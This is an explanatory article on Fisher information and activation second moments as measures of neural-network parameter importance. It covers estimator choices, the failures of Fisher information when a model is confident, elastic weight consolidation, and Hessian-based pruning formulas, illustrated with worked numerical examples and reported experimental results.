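# Fisher information and activation covariance as measures of parameter importance

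## Why the importance of a weight depends on the data

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers. Its weights, or parameters, are the multipliers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. A measure of parameter importance scores each weight or group of weights by how much the network's behaviour depends on it. Engineers use these scores to decide which weights to delete (pruning), which to store with fewer digits (quantization), and which to hold nearly fixed while the network learns a second task (continual learning). Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, use them to decide which weights to examine more closely.

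Many of these scores are based on one of two averages over a sample of data. Fisher information measures how much the network's output distribution changes when a parameter changes. The second moment of the activations, which papers often call the activation covariance, measures how strongly a layer's inputs are active and which ones are active together. A small example shows why a weight's score should depend on data.

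### One neuron, two inputs

Suppose a neuron has inputs x₁ and x₂ and output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1. Over four typical examples, x₁ is 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, while x₂ is 3, 5, 3 and 5. Deleting w₁ moves the output by 0.02 on each example, so the mean squared change is 0.0004. Deleting w₂ moves it by 0.3 or 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.17. By this measure, w₂ matters about 400 times more than w₁, although it is twenty times smaller and choosing by size alone would delete it.

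Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use a two-input neuron of this kind to argue against magnitude pruning, the practice of deleting the smallest weights first. *Neural network relief* (2021) had already made the point that a large weight times a weak signal adds little to the neuron, as long as the signal is weak for most of the data. Such uneven inputs are realistic. Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that, once language models reach roughly 6 billion parameters, a few of their internal values grow to about 100 times the typical size. Magnitude pruning does have the advantage of requiring "no gradients, no data", as Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*.

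A real layer has thousands of neurons side by side. Its weights form a *weight matrix*, with one row per output and one column per input. The neuron above is a matrix with the single row (2, 0.1). *Activations* are the values that pass through the network while it processes a particular input, so x₁ = 0.01 is an activation. A *gradient* is a list of derivatives, which measure how fast some quantity changes as each of several numbers changes. On the first example, the gradient of y with respect to the two weights is (0.01, 3), which is the pair of inputs. Changing w₂ therefore changes the output 300 times as much as changing w₁ by the same amount, and this ratio depends only on the inputs, not on the values of the weights.

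### From examples to averages

The *second moment* of a vector x is the matrix E[xxᵀ], which holds the average over the data of the product of each pair of entries of x. For the four examples it is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.0001 and 17 on the diagonal, the mean squares of x₁ and x₂. The off-diagonal entries, the mean of x₁x₂, happen to be zero. The damage from deleting a weight is its square times the matching diagonal entry, which is 4 × 0.0001 for w₁ and 0.01 × 17 for w₂.

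*Covariance* is the same average after subtracting the mean from each entry. The mean of x₂ is 4, so its variance is only 1, while its second moment is 17. If an engineer deletes w₂ and changes nothing else, the output loses 0.4 on average, and the second moment includes that loss. If the engineer also adds a constant 0.4 to the neuron, only the variation around the mean is lost, and covariance is the right measure. Papers do not always use the word this strictly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) refers to "covariance matrices" but adds up raw products without subtracting a mean, so these are second moments.

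The off-diagonal entries of the second-moment matrix matter when inputs vary together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have weights 1 and −1, so the output is always zero. Deleting either weight alone would do damage, but deleting both would do none. The full matrix predicts all three cases correctly, while the diagonal alone wrongly predicts damage when both weights are deleted.

All of this is an instance of a more general tool. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does, and for a small change δ to the weights θ the *second-order expansion* of the loss is

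L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If L = 3θ² for a single weight, the Hessian is 6, and a step of 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 6 × 0.01 = 0.03. At the end of training the gradient should be close to zero, so the curvature term accounts for most of the predicted change in loss. If the loss for the neuron is half the mean squared change in its output, the Hessian is E[xxᵀ] and the expansion is exact for weight changes of any size.

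Because of that identity, recorded activations can be used in place of curvature, and several methods for pruning and quantizing language models use it one layer at a time. But the identity holds only for a layer's own output. Describing the curvature of the whole network's loss takes a much larger matrix, since the Hessian for P parameters has P² entries. The smallest network that Berman and colleagues tested has 55,050 parameters, so its full Hessian would have about three billion entries.

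The output of a whole language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one), so squared differences are no longer the natural measure of change. The usual replacement is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is the log ratio of the two distributions averaged under the first. If a model gave "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1 before pruning and gives each 0.5 afterwards, the divergence is 0.37 from old to new but 0.51 from new to old, so the order matters. For small changes to the weights, the two directions give nearly the same value, and the divergence is approximately another quadratic form, with the Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

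Engineers compute these statistics by running a small body of data, called the *calibration set*, through a trained network. Sun and colleagues, for example, use 128 sequences from C4, a collection of web text. Every score based on the statistics depends on the calibration set. Replacing it with four examples on which x₁ is active and x₂ is inactive reverses the ranking of the two weights, even though the network has not changed.

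### Three ways to study a weight matrix

Some researchers analyse the weights alone, usually with the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction, and a gain. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this decomposition to analyse CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without any data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a more extreme case, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network.

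Applied to the neuron above, the singular value decomposition yields one piece, with a gain just over 2 and a direction almost entirely along x₁, the silent input. This repeats the mistake of magnitude pruning in different coordinates. Training data do influence the weights, however, and Merullo and colleagues raise the possibility that a matrix's largest singular directions line up with the directions in which its inputs are largest. If so, the weights alone would serve as a rough guide to the data. This alignment isn't guaranteed, because under plain gradient descent a weight that multiplies a silent input receives almost no gradient and stays near its initial value, whether large or small.

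A second difficulty comes from how networks store information. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that stands for some property of the input. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. A network uses *superposition* when it stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of zero. That error is tolerable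 because two features are seldom active together.

The error is more of a nuisance for anyone reading weights, because it produces connections between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and describe them as essentially noise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) gives a clear example from a trained one-layer model. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Yet the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The input to this connection is active, but the connection matters little because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it, so a good score has to account for what happens downstream of a weight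 as well as what enters it.

Reading weights directly sometimes works. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in a language model whose strongest direct connections to the vocabulary are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to when it activates. The same feature has an extremely strong connection to one in an earlier layer, and that connection does explain its behaviour. A reader cannot tell from the sizes of the weights which of these connections expl​ain the feature's behaviour.

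The next approach keeps the weights and adds a summary of the data whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. For a layer with d inputs, the summary may be d numbers, the mean square of each input, or d × d numbers, the full second-moment matrix. To compute it, we run the calibration set through the network, add the products of each activation's entries to a running total, discard the activation, and divide by the number of tokens at the end. Merullo and colleagues do this over about 20 million tokens. They also keep a running total for the gradients at the layer's output, which adds the downstream information needed in the "utions" example.

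Finally, a researcher can keep the activations on every input and examine what each weight contributed each time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a network does not appear to use all of its parameters on every input. Some weights respond only to a direction in which the current activation has no component, so they contribute nothing. Others feed a unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. The set of unused weights changes from one input to the next, and averaging over inputs obscures those changes.

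Their study uses all three approaches on one small language model, which makes the differences easy to see. They split the weights of an attention layer (the part of the model that lets one token draw on earlier ones) into simple pieces, and calculated from the weights how strongly each pair of pieces could interact. This measure is nominally static, but it still depended on whether each piece's average activation in the data is positive or negative. To compare parts of the layer, they weighted each direction by how much the data vary along it. They also measured how much each pair contributed on individual prompts. One piece is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the output only when a word like "it" or "there" comes just before the verb, a condition that can't be inferred from the piece's average activity.

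The price of keeping everything is storage. The table counts the numbers that each approach must hold about the data, for a single layer.

| What is kept besides the weights | Width d | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Mean square of each input | d | 4,096 |
| Full second moment | d × d | about 16.8 million |
| Every activation | d per token | about 33 trillion for 8 billion tokens |

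The width in the last column is that of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that the activations at one point in that model take up 8 kilobytes per token, compared with 2 bytes for the text itself, and it regenerated activations as needed instead of saving them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) saved activations to train small auxiliary networks that search for features. The activations from one location in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, stored about 110 petabytes.

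A full second moment for that single Gemma 2 location would fit in about 50 megabytes, roughly two million times less. A reduction that large has to lose some information, as the two-input neuron shows. The mean square of x₁ was 0.0001, because x₁ was always 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose instead that x₁ is 10 or −10 on one input in a million and exactly zero on the rest. Its mean square is again 0.0001, and every score computed from the second moment is the same in both cases. But deleting w₁ barely changes the output in the first case, while in the second it shifts the output by 20 on the rare input, forty times the largest shift that deleting w₂ can cause. This raises the question of which facts about a network are preserved when its data is reduced to second moments.

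## Fisher information: how far the output distribution moves when a parameter moves

A classifier or a language model assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible answer y for an input x. Statisticians call the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights the *score*. The Fisher information is the second moment of the score:

F = E_x E_y [s sᵀ], where s = ∇ log p(y|x).

F averages over inputs x from the data and answers y from the model, weighting each possible answer by the probability the model gives it. Computing F therefore requires no labels, so unlabelled text is enough for a language model. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives this definition and the practical version, which replaces the true distribution of inputs with a finite sample.

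Take a model with a single weight w, an input fixed at x = 1, and two possible answers, "yes" and "no". It gives "yes" the probability p = σ(w), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. The score is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no", so

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is largest, at 0.25, when the model is undecided, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes sure of either answer.

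### From divergence to a quadratic form

Suppose the weights move from θ to θ + δ. For one input, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old output distribution to the new one is the average, under the old one, of log p_θ(y|x) − log p_θ+δ(y|x). Expanding the second logarithm around θ gives

D ≈ 0 − E_y[s]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ E_y[∇² log p] δ.

The constant term is zero because a distribution has zero divergence from itself. The linear term is zero because the average score is zero. This follows because p times ∇ log p equals ∇p, and the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero. Berman and colleagues argue more briefly that the divergence is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, so that point is a minimum and the slope there must be zero.

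For the last term, the second derivative of log p equals ∇²p/p − ssᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p under p is the sum of ∇²p over all answers, which is again zero because the probabilities add up to one. Only −E_y[ssᵀ] remains, and averaging over inputs gives

D ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

The error is of third order in δ.

The same algebra shows that F is the expected Hessian of the loss −log p(y|x) when the expectation is over the model's own answers. The training loss uses the labels in the data instead, so its Hessian is generally a different matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, describe the difference for the usual losses, squared error and softmax classification (the softmax extends the sigmoid to many answers). For these losses, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first is the curvature of the loss as a function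 of the network's outputs, expressed in terms of the weights, and it equals F. The second is the network's errors multiplied by the curvature of its outputs as functions of the weights. This second part is zero when the network fits every label perfectly, or when the outputs are linear in the weights. The one-weight model's output before the sigmoid is linear in its weight, so its Hessian is p(1 − p) whichever label the data contain.

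### Four ways to estimate it

F has as many entries as the Hessian, so most applications keep only the diagonal, which is the mean squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to each weight. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) also keeps some of the interactions between weights. Even for the diagonal, implementations differ in how they compute the two averages, and papers seldom include this detail.

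The *exact* estimator computes a gradient for every possible answer to every input, squares each entry, and weights the result by the model's probability for that answer. The amount of computation grows with the number of answers, so the method is practical for a ten-class image problem but not for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

Drawing one answer per input from the model's own distribution avoids most of this computation. The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy when the model is confident. At p = 0.999, the squared score is 0.000001 for "yes" and 0.998 for "no", so nearly all of F comes from an answer that the model gives once in a thousand draws. With 128 such inputs, there is an 88% chance of never drawing "no", in which case the estimate is about a thousand times too small.

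The *empirical Fisher* uses the labels in the data instead of labels sampled from the model. If every label in this example is "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.000001 instead of 0.000999, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct it. If one label in a thousand is "no", the empirical Fisher approaches the right value as the dataset grows.

Martens and others had already cautioned against this substitution, but the paper by Kunstner and colleagues became the standard reference for the warning. They show that the empirical Fisher approaches F at a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its size. They consider both conditions unlikely in deep learning, where large networks fit their training labels almost perfectly. A model can also be accurate without meeting the first condition. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical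 Fisher matched F well only for the well-specified model, which classified 73% of cases correctly, while the misspecified models classified at least 85% correctly. They also point out that sampling a label takes no longer than looking one up, so speed is a poor reason to prefer the empirical version.

The crudest estimator squares the combined gradient of a whole batch of examples. For two examples with derivatives of 3 and −3, it gives 0, whereas the mean of the squares is 9. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, traces this version to the software library PyTorch, whose ordinary batch operations return only the combined gradient. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common version in that field.

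The squared sum of scores recovers F on average if the labels come from the model, because the scores for different examples are then independent with mean zero, so their cross terms average to zero. This cancellation fails when the labels come from the data. Most programs also average the loss over a batch, which changes the scale. If the gradients are independent with mean zero, the square of an average over 128 examples is typically 128 times smaller than the square for one example.

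### Does the choice of estimator matter?

van de Ven compared the estimators in elastic weight consolidation, which trains a network on a new task while penalizing changes to weights with high Fisher information on the old one. The experiments used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each split into five tasks of two classes. A network learned the five tasks one after another, with a separate output layer for each, and van de Ven repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds. For each estimator, the comparison uses the penalty strength that worked best.

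On Split MNIST, every estimator reached about 99%, compared with 85.41% without protection, so the benchmark was too easy to show differences between them. The results on Split CIFAR-10 are more informative.

| Estimator | Final accuracy, % (± standard error) | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training inputs | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 random inputs | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
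| One sampled label per input | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared batch gradients | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No protection | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

All the estimators beat no protection by about 14 points or more, far more than the noise. The differences among them are much less certain. The exact version leads the empirical one by only 1.63 points, about 1.6 standard errors of the difference if the runs are independent, which is below the usual threshold of two. Van de Ven nevertheless describes exact computation as substantially better, while calling the gap between sampled and empirical labels inconclusive. The practical advice is still sensible, because exact computation on 500 inputs was among the least computationally demanding options and scored nearly as well as the full version.

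A Fisher estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because researchers tune the strength of the penalty. This tuning compensates for any error common to all weights, leaving only errors in their relative importance. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did, so van de Ven advises against copying a penalty strength from another paper.

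### Reusing the optimizer's squared gradients

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size for each weight using a moving average of that weight's squared gradient. This average closely resembles a Fisher diagonal. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the average, which they call the "Squisher", could replace the Fisher diagonal without extra computation. Unlike the exact Fisher diagonal, the Squisher squares batch gradients, uses labels from the data, and includes gradients from earlier in training. At Adam's usual setting, it averages over roughly the last thousand steps, during which the weights were changing.

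The pruning experiment used VGG-13, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Each weight's score was half its square times its Fisher value. With 75% of the weights deleted, accuracy was 64.8% using the Fisher diagonal, 63.9% using the Squisher, and 58.8% using random deletion. With 50% deleted, the figures were 66.9%, 65.9% and 64.0%, in the same order. The Fisher diagonal's small lead at 75% did not hold when the network was trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 15 before deletion. In that case, accuracy was 64.3% with the Squisher and 64.0% with the Fisher diagonal.

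This comparison is limited support for Fisher information because Li and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, so they compared one approximation with another. Both pruning scores also contain the squared weight, and the experiment didn't include magnitude pruning, so we can't tell how much of the advantage over random deletion comes from the gradients. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large, used squared gradients alone to choose which weights should keep their new values, and reset the others. Average scores on a set of language tasks were 82.4 with the Fisher diagonal, 82.3 with the Squisher and 73.2 with a random choice.

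The scale of the importance estimates matters for elastic weight consolidation, but not for ranking parameters. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the rescaled Squisher gave 75.30% accuracy, close to the 75.96% from the Fisher diagonal. When the penalty strength was left at the value used for the Fisher diagonal, the Squisher gave 61.53%, about the same as no protection (61.82%).

The time saved varies just as much. Computing the Fisher diagonal took 2.5 seconds for the pruning experiment but about eight hours for an experiment that merged eight language models. Developers rarely publish the optimizer's records with the weights, so anyone who downloads a model will usually have to compute the Fisher diagonal anyway.

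### When the model is confident

All these methods estimate F, or something close to it, at the trained weights. Even the exact value of F can poorly predict the effect of setting a weight to zero. In the one-weight model, setting w to zero makes the two outcomes equally likely. The table compares the predicted divergence, ½Fw², with the true divergence, both in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

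| Probability p before deletion | Weight w | F = p(1 − p) | Predicted divergence | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.217 | 0.368 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| 0.99999 | 11.51 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 0.693 |

At p = 0.6 the formula is nearly exact. At p = 0.999 it predicts about 0.024 nats, but the true value is about 0.685, roughly 29 times more. A pruning method that ranked weights by these predictions would first delete the weight behind the most confident answer, even though deleting it does the most damage.

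This happens because the sigmoid is almost flat at large w. A small change in the weight barely moves a probability of 0.999, and F measures this correctly. Deleting the weight moves it a long way, into the steep part of the curve around zero, and the value of F at the starting point contains almost no information about that part. Martens notes that F matches the divergence only in small neighbourhoods. The softmax flattens in the same way when one answer has nearly all the probability. With squared error and a fixed noise level, by contrast, F does not depend on how well the model fits.

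One remedy is to evaluate F at more than one point. Berman and colleagues treat pruning as a path from the weight's current value to zero and integrate the square root of F along it to get a length. For the weight at p = 0.999, half the squared length is about 1.14 nats. This is above the true value but much closer to it than the single-point estimate of 0.024, and the measure grows with confidence, as it should.

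In their experiments, most of the benefit came from simply recomputing F after each round of pruning. Each method was measured by the area under its curve of retained accuracy, where 1 would mean no loss until every weight was gone. For a small vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) on CIFAR-10, a score that multiplies each weight's size by the square root of F reached an area of 0.751 with F computed once and 0.791 with F recomputed. Also following each weight's path to zero left the area at 0.791 and increased the computation time from 37 seconds to 4.6 days. These networks had 81% accuracy before pruning, and their outputs were far from saturated on many inputs, so the result may not carry over to a model whose outputs are mostly saturated.

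### Saturation in elastic weight consolidation

Continual learning has the same problem, because training on the next task can move old weights a long way even though it doesn't delete them. The penalty barely restrains a weight with a tiny Fisher value. Programs compute the penalty just after the network has finished learning a task, when it is likely to be most confident about that task's examples, which tends to make Fisher values small.

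In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) identify these vanishing gradients as a main reason the method has performed poorly. With softmax outputs, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives all approach zero when the network is confident and correct. Liu and Chang use the labels in the data, which makes the Fisher information shrink faster. If the correct class has probability 1 − ε, the true Fisher information shrinks in proportion to ε, but this empirical version shrinks in proportion to ε². Sampling labels from the network's predictions would therefore slow the decline but not stop it.

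To fix this, they flip the sign of every output before the softmax when computing importance. The "yes" that had probability 0.999 now has 0.001, and its squared score rises from 0.000001 to 0.998. This gives large values to the weights that produce confident answers, but the result is no longer the model's Fisher information or an estimate of any divergence.

Liu and Chang report that the modified method raised final accuracy from 5.76% to 58.94% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes learned at the start and the rest in ten steps. In a sequence of four tasks that combine images and text, the network lost 90.66% of what it had gained on the second task with standard elastic weight consolidation, compared with 27.48% with the modified method. Some of the improvement may reflect a weak baseline, since Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in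 which van de Ven found the batched estimator.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, obtained less favourable results for sign-flipping. On ImageNet-R, a collection of 200 object classes, sign-flipping scored 56.9% and the ordinary method 59.8%. The two methods did equally well on a sequence of language tasks, but sign-flipping was much better at labelling the regions of an image.

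Wiest explains more generally that the empirical Fisher measures how much each example's loss would change under a small step, which is small for a well-fitted example. But a small loss now doesn't mean that forgetting the example later would be harmless. Wiest proposes dividing each example's contribution by the squared length of its gradient at the network's output. In the one-weight model, this cancels the factor (p − y)² and leaves x², so the average over the data is the second moment of the input and no longer depends on confidence. To avoid dividing by zero, Wiest adds a small constant to the divisor, set to 1% of the median squared length, so examples with squared lengths far below that constant still contribute little.

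The correction also limits the influence of wrong labels, which produce large gradients in a network that has otherwise learned the task. Wiest trained a small two-class network after flipping 5% of the labels. Averaged over 20 seeds, the flipped examples contributed 78% of the sum of the empirical Fisher's diagonal before the correction and 5.4% after it.

For the main test, Wiest chose the penalty strengths on separate validation data and ran ten orderings of the ImageNet-R classes. The confidence correction raised final accuracy from 64.16% to 66.16%, a gain of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). It produced no gain on the language benchmark TRACE (−0.11 points, interval −1.48 to 1.27). In the same ImageNet-R experiments, a version of F with sampled labels scored 0.61 points higher than the empirical Fisher, but the interval (−0.21 to 1.44) includes zero, so the result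 is inconclusive, as it was for van de Ven. Training on all the classes together gave 81.99%, so the correction closed only about a ninth of the gap between the empirical Fisher and joint training.

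## Fisher-weighted importance in continual learning and pruning

A network that has learned one task usually loses it while training on another, because the new gradients change weights that the old task depends on. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Elastic weight consolidation limits it by adding a penalty to the loss of the new task, L_B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

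Here θ* holds the weights at the end of the old task, Fᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on the old task's data, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compare the penalty to a spring on each weight that is stiffer where F is larger.

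Suppose a single weight has the old value 0, the new task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², and λ is 1. The total loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + F). With F = 9 the weight moves only to 0.1, and with F = 0.01 it moves to 0.99, close to the new task's optimum of 1.

### The penalty as a Gaussian posterior

The quadratic form comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for tasks A and B are independent given the weights, then

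log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, summed over the examples. Everything the network learned from A is in the posterior p(θ | A), so training on B doesn't require A's data. But a network's posterior has no usable formula, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on θ*. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, with coefficients set by the precisions, or inverse variances. Near a good minimum, a weight's precision after N examples is about N times F. If F = 0.25 and N = 10,000, the precision is about 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 1/√2500 = 0.02.

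Taken literally, this argument also implies that λ should be 1 if both losses are averages over the same number of examples. In practice, researchers tune λ, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 in their video game experiments.

The Gaussian also has no interactions between weights, because the method keeps only the diagonal of F. If two inputs are always equal, the method penalizes equal and opposite changes to their weights, even though these cancel out. The penalty is also too small for changes that add up. Suppose both inputs are always 1 and the loss is squared error with unit noise, so that all four entries of F are 1. Raising both weights by t raises the output by 2t, so the penalty should be ½(2t)² = 2t², but the diagonal gives only t².

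### How well the springs hold

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks that each shuffle the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first task soon after starting the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second one properly. When the penalty was weighted by Fisher information, the network learned the second task and retained the first. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly less efficient learning on new tasks. Li and colleagues tested the method only in settings where the network is given the task's identity, citing earlier evidence that it performs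 poorly elsewhere.

In the video-game experiment, one network was trained on ten Atari games in turn. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, awarded for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 without the penalty. With it, the network learned to play several games but did not match ten separately trained networks.

To investigate this shortfall, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on the game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with small F did less harm than noise spread evenly over all weights, so the diagonal carries some information about importance. But noise confined to directions in which F predicted no effect did as much harm as the noise concentrated on small F. They concluded that the method underestimates the importance of some weights. F describes only small changes, so a larger change can do damage even where F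 is zero.

### Choosing which weights to train

Users of a language model don't have the data it was trained on, so they can't readily compute F for the abilities it already has. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) instead compute the empirical Fisher diagonal on the new task, train only the 0.1% of weights with the largest values, and freeze the rest. This reverses the role of F in elastic weight consolidation, which restrains the weights with large F.

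They also propose a normalized score, which divides the size of the average gradient by the root mean square gradient. A weight whose gradients nearly cancel across examples scores near 0, however large its F. A weight with a gradient of 0.1 on every example has an F of 0.01, but its normalized score is close to the maximum of 1.

Wang and colleagues trained three language models on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, with 1,000 examples per task. They then used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to test whether the models could still program. The table shows results for two of the models, averaged over three task orders.

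| Method | Llama3-8B, HumanEval | Llama3-8B, new tasks | Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | Qwen3-14B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 0.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 44.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.8 | 34.7 | 58.1 | 45.0 |
| Train 0.1%, chosen by output size | 2.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 47.0 |
| Train 0.1%, chosen by F | 30.7 | 41.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Train 0.1%, chosen by normalized score | 34.2 | 46.5 | 58.9 | 50.9 |

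On Llama3-8B, the choice of weights clearly matters. Training a small set of weights selected by F preserved much of the model's programming ability, while training an equally small set selected by the size of their outputs destroyed it. The comparison did not include random selection, which would have shown how much F adds beyond the effect of training so few weights. On Qwen3-14B, which received one pass over each task instead of five, selection by F retained less programming ability than ordinary training of every weight. Selection by the normalized score retained about as much as ordinary training and did better on the new tasks.

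Elastic weight consolidation had little chance to succeed in the experiment behind this table, where it looks ineffective. Its penalty used Fisher values from earlier tasks in the sequence, but the models had learned to program before the sequence began. Wang and colleagues also set λ to 0.5, although the best value can vary by orders of magnitude depending on how the code computes F. On Qwen3-14B, the results are so close to those of unprotected training that the penalty may have been too weak to have any effect.

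### Formulas for deleting a weight

To delete weight k is to change it by −θₖ. Substituting this change into the second-order expansion of the loss gives

ΔL ≈ −gₖθₖ + ½Hₖₖθₖ².

The gradient gₖ is zero at a minimum, which leaves ½Hₖₖθₖ². In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed a measure of this kind as a weight's *saliency*, the predicted rise in loss when the weight is set to zero. They wanted to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency", which holds only if the loss curves equally in every weight's direction.

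This formula keeps the surviving weights where they are. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, let them adjust, in a method they named Optimal Brain Surgeon. The problem is to find the change δ that minimizes ½δᵀHδ while setting δₖ to −θₖ. At the minimum, Hδ must be zero in every entry except the k-th, because any other nonzero entry would mean that some surviving weight could still move and lower the loss. So δ is a multiple of the k-th column of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Choosing the multiple that makes δₖ = −θₖ gives

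δ = −θₖ H⁻¹eₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ, with cost θₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ),

where eₖ is the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has curvature 1, and their interaction in the Hessian H is 0.9 because their inputs are nearly identical. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting either one increases the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian, 1/0.19, to predict an increase of only 0.095, and it raises the surviving weight from 1 to 1.9 to compensate for most of the deleted weight's effect. If the Hessian is diagonal, changing the surviving weight cannot compensate for the deletion, and the two formulas agree.

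Hassibi and Stork report that Optimal Brain Surgeon prunes more weights than magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage for the same training error. Their recursion builds the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ from the training data, but the matrix still has n² entries for n weights. SparseGPT, a pruning method for large language models, therefore applies the Surgeon formula to one layer at a time.

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, avoid second derivatives altogether. They replace Hₖₖ with the empirical Fisher diagonal, which gives the score

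½θₖ²Fₖₖ, where Fₖₖ is the mean of gₖ² over the examples.

Training already computes the gradients, so the score adds little work. Theis and colleagues dropped the term −gₖθₖ because they assumed that training had reached a minimum, and they found that including it made pruning worse.

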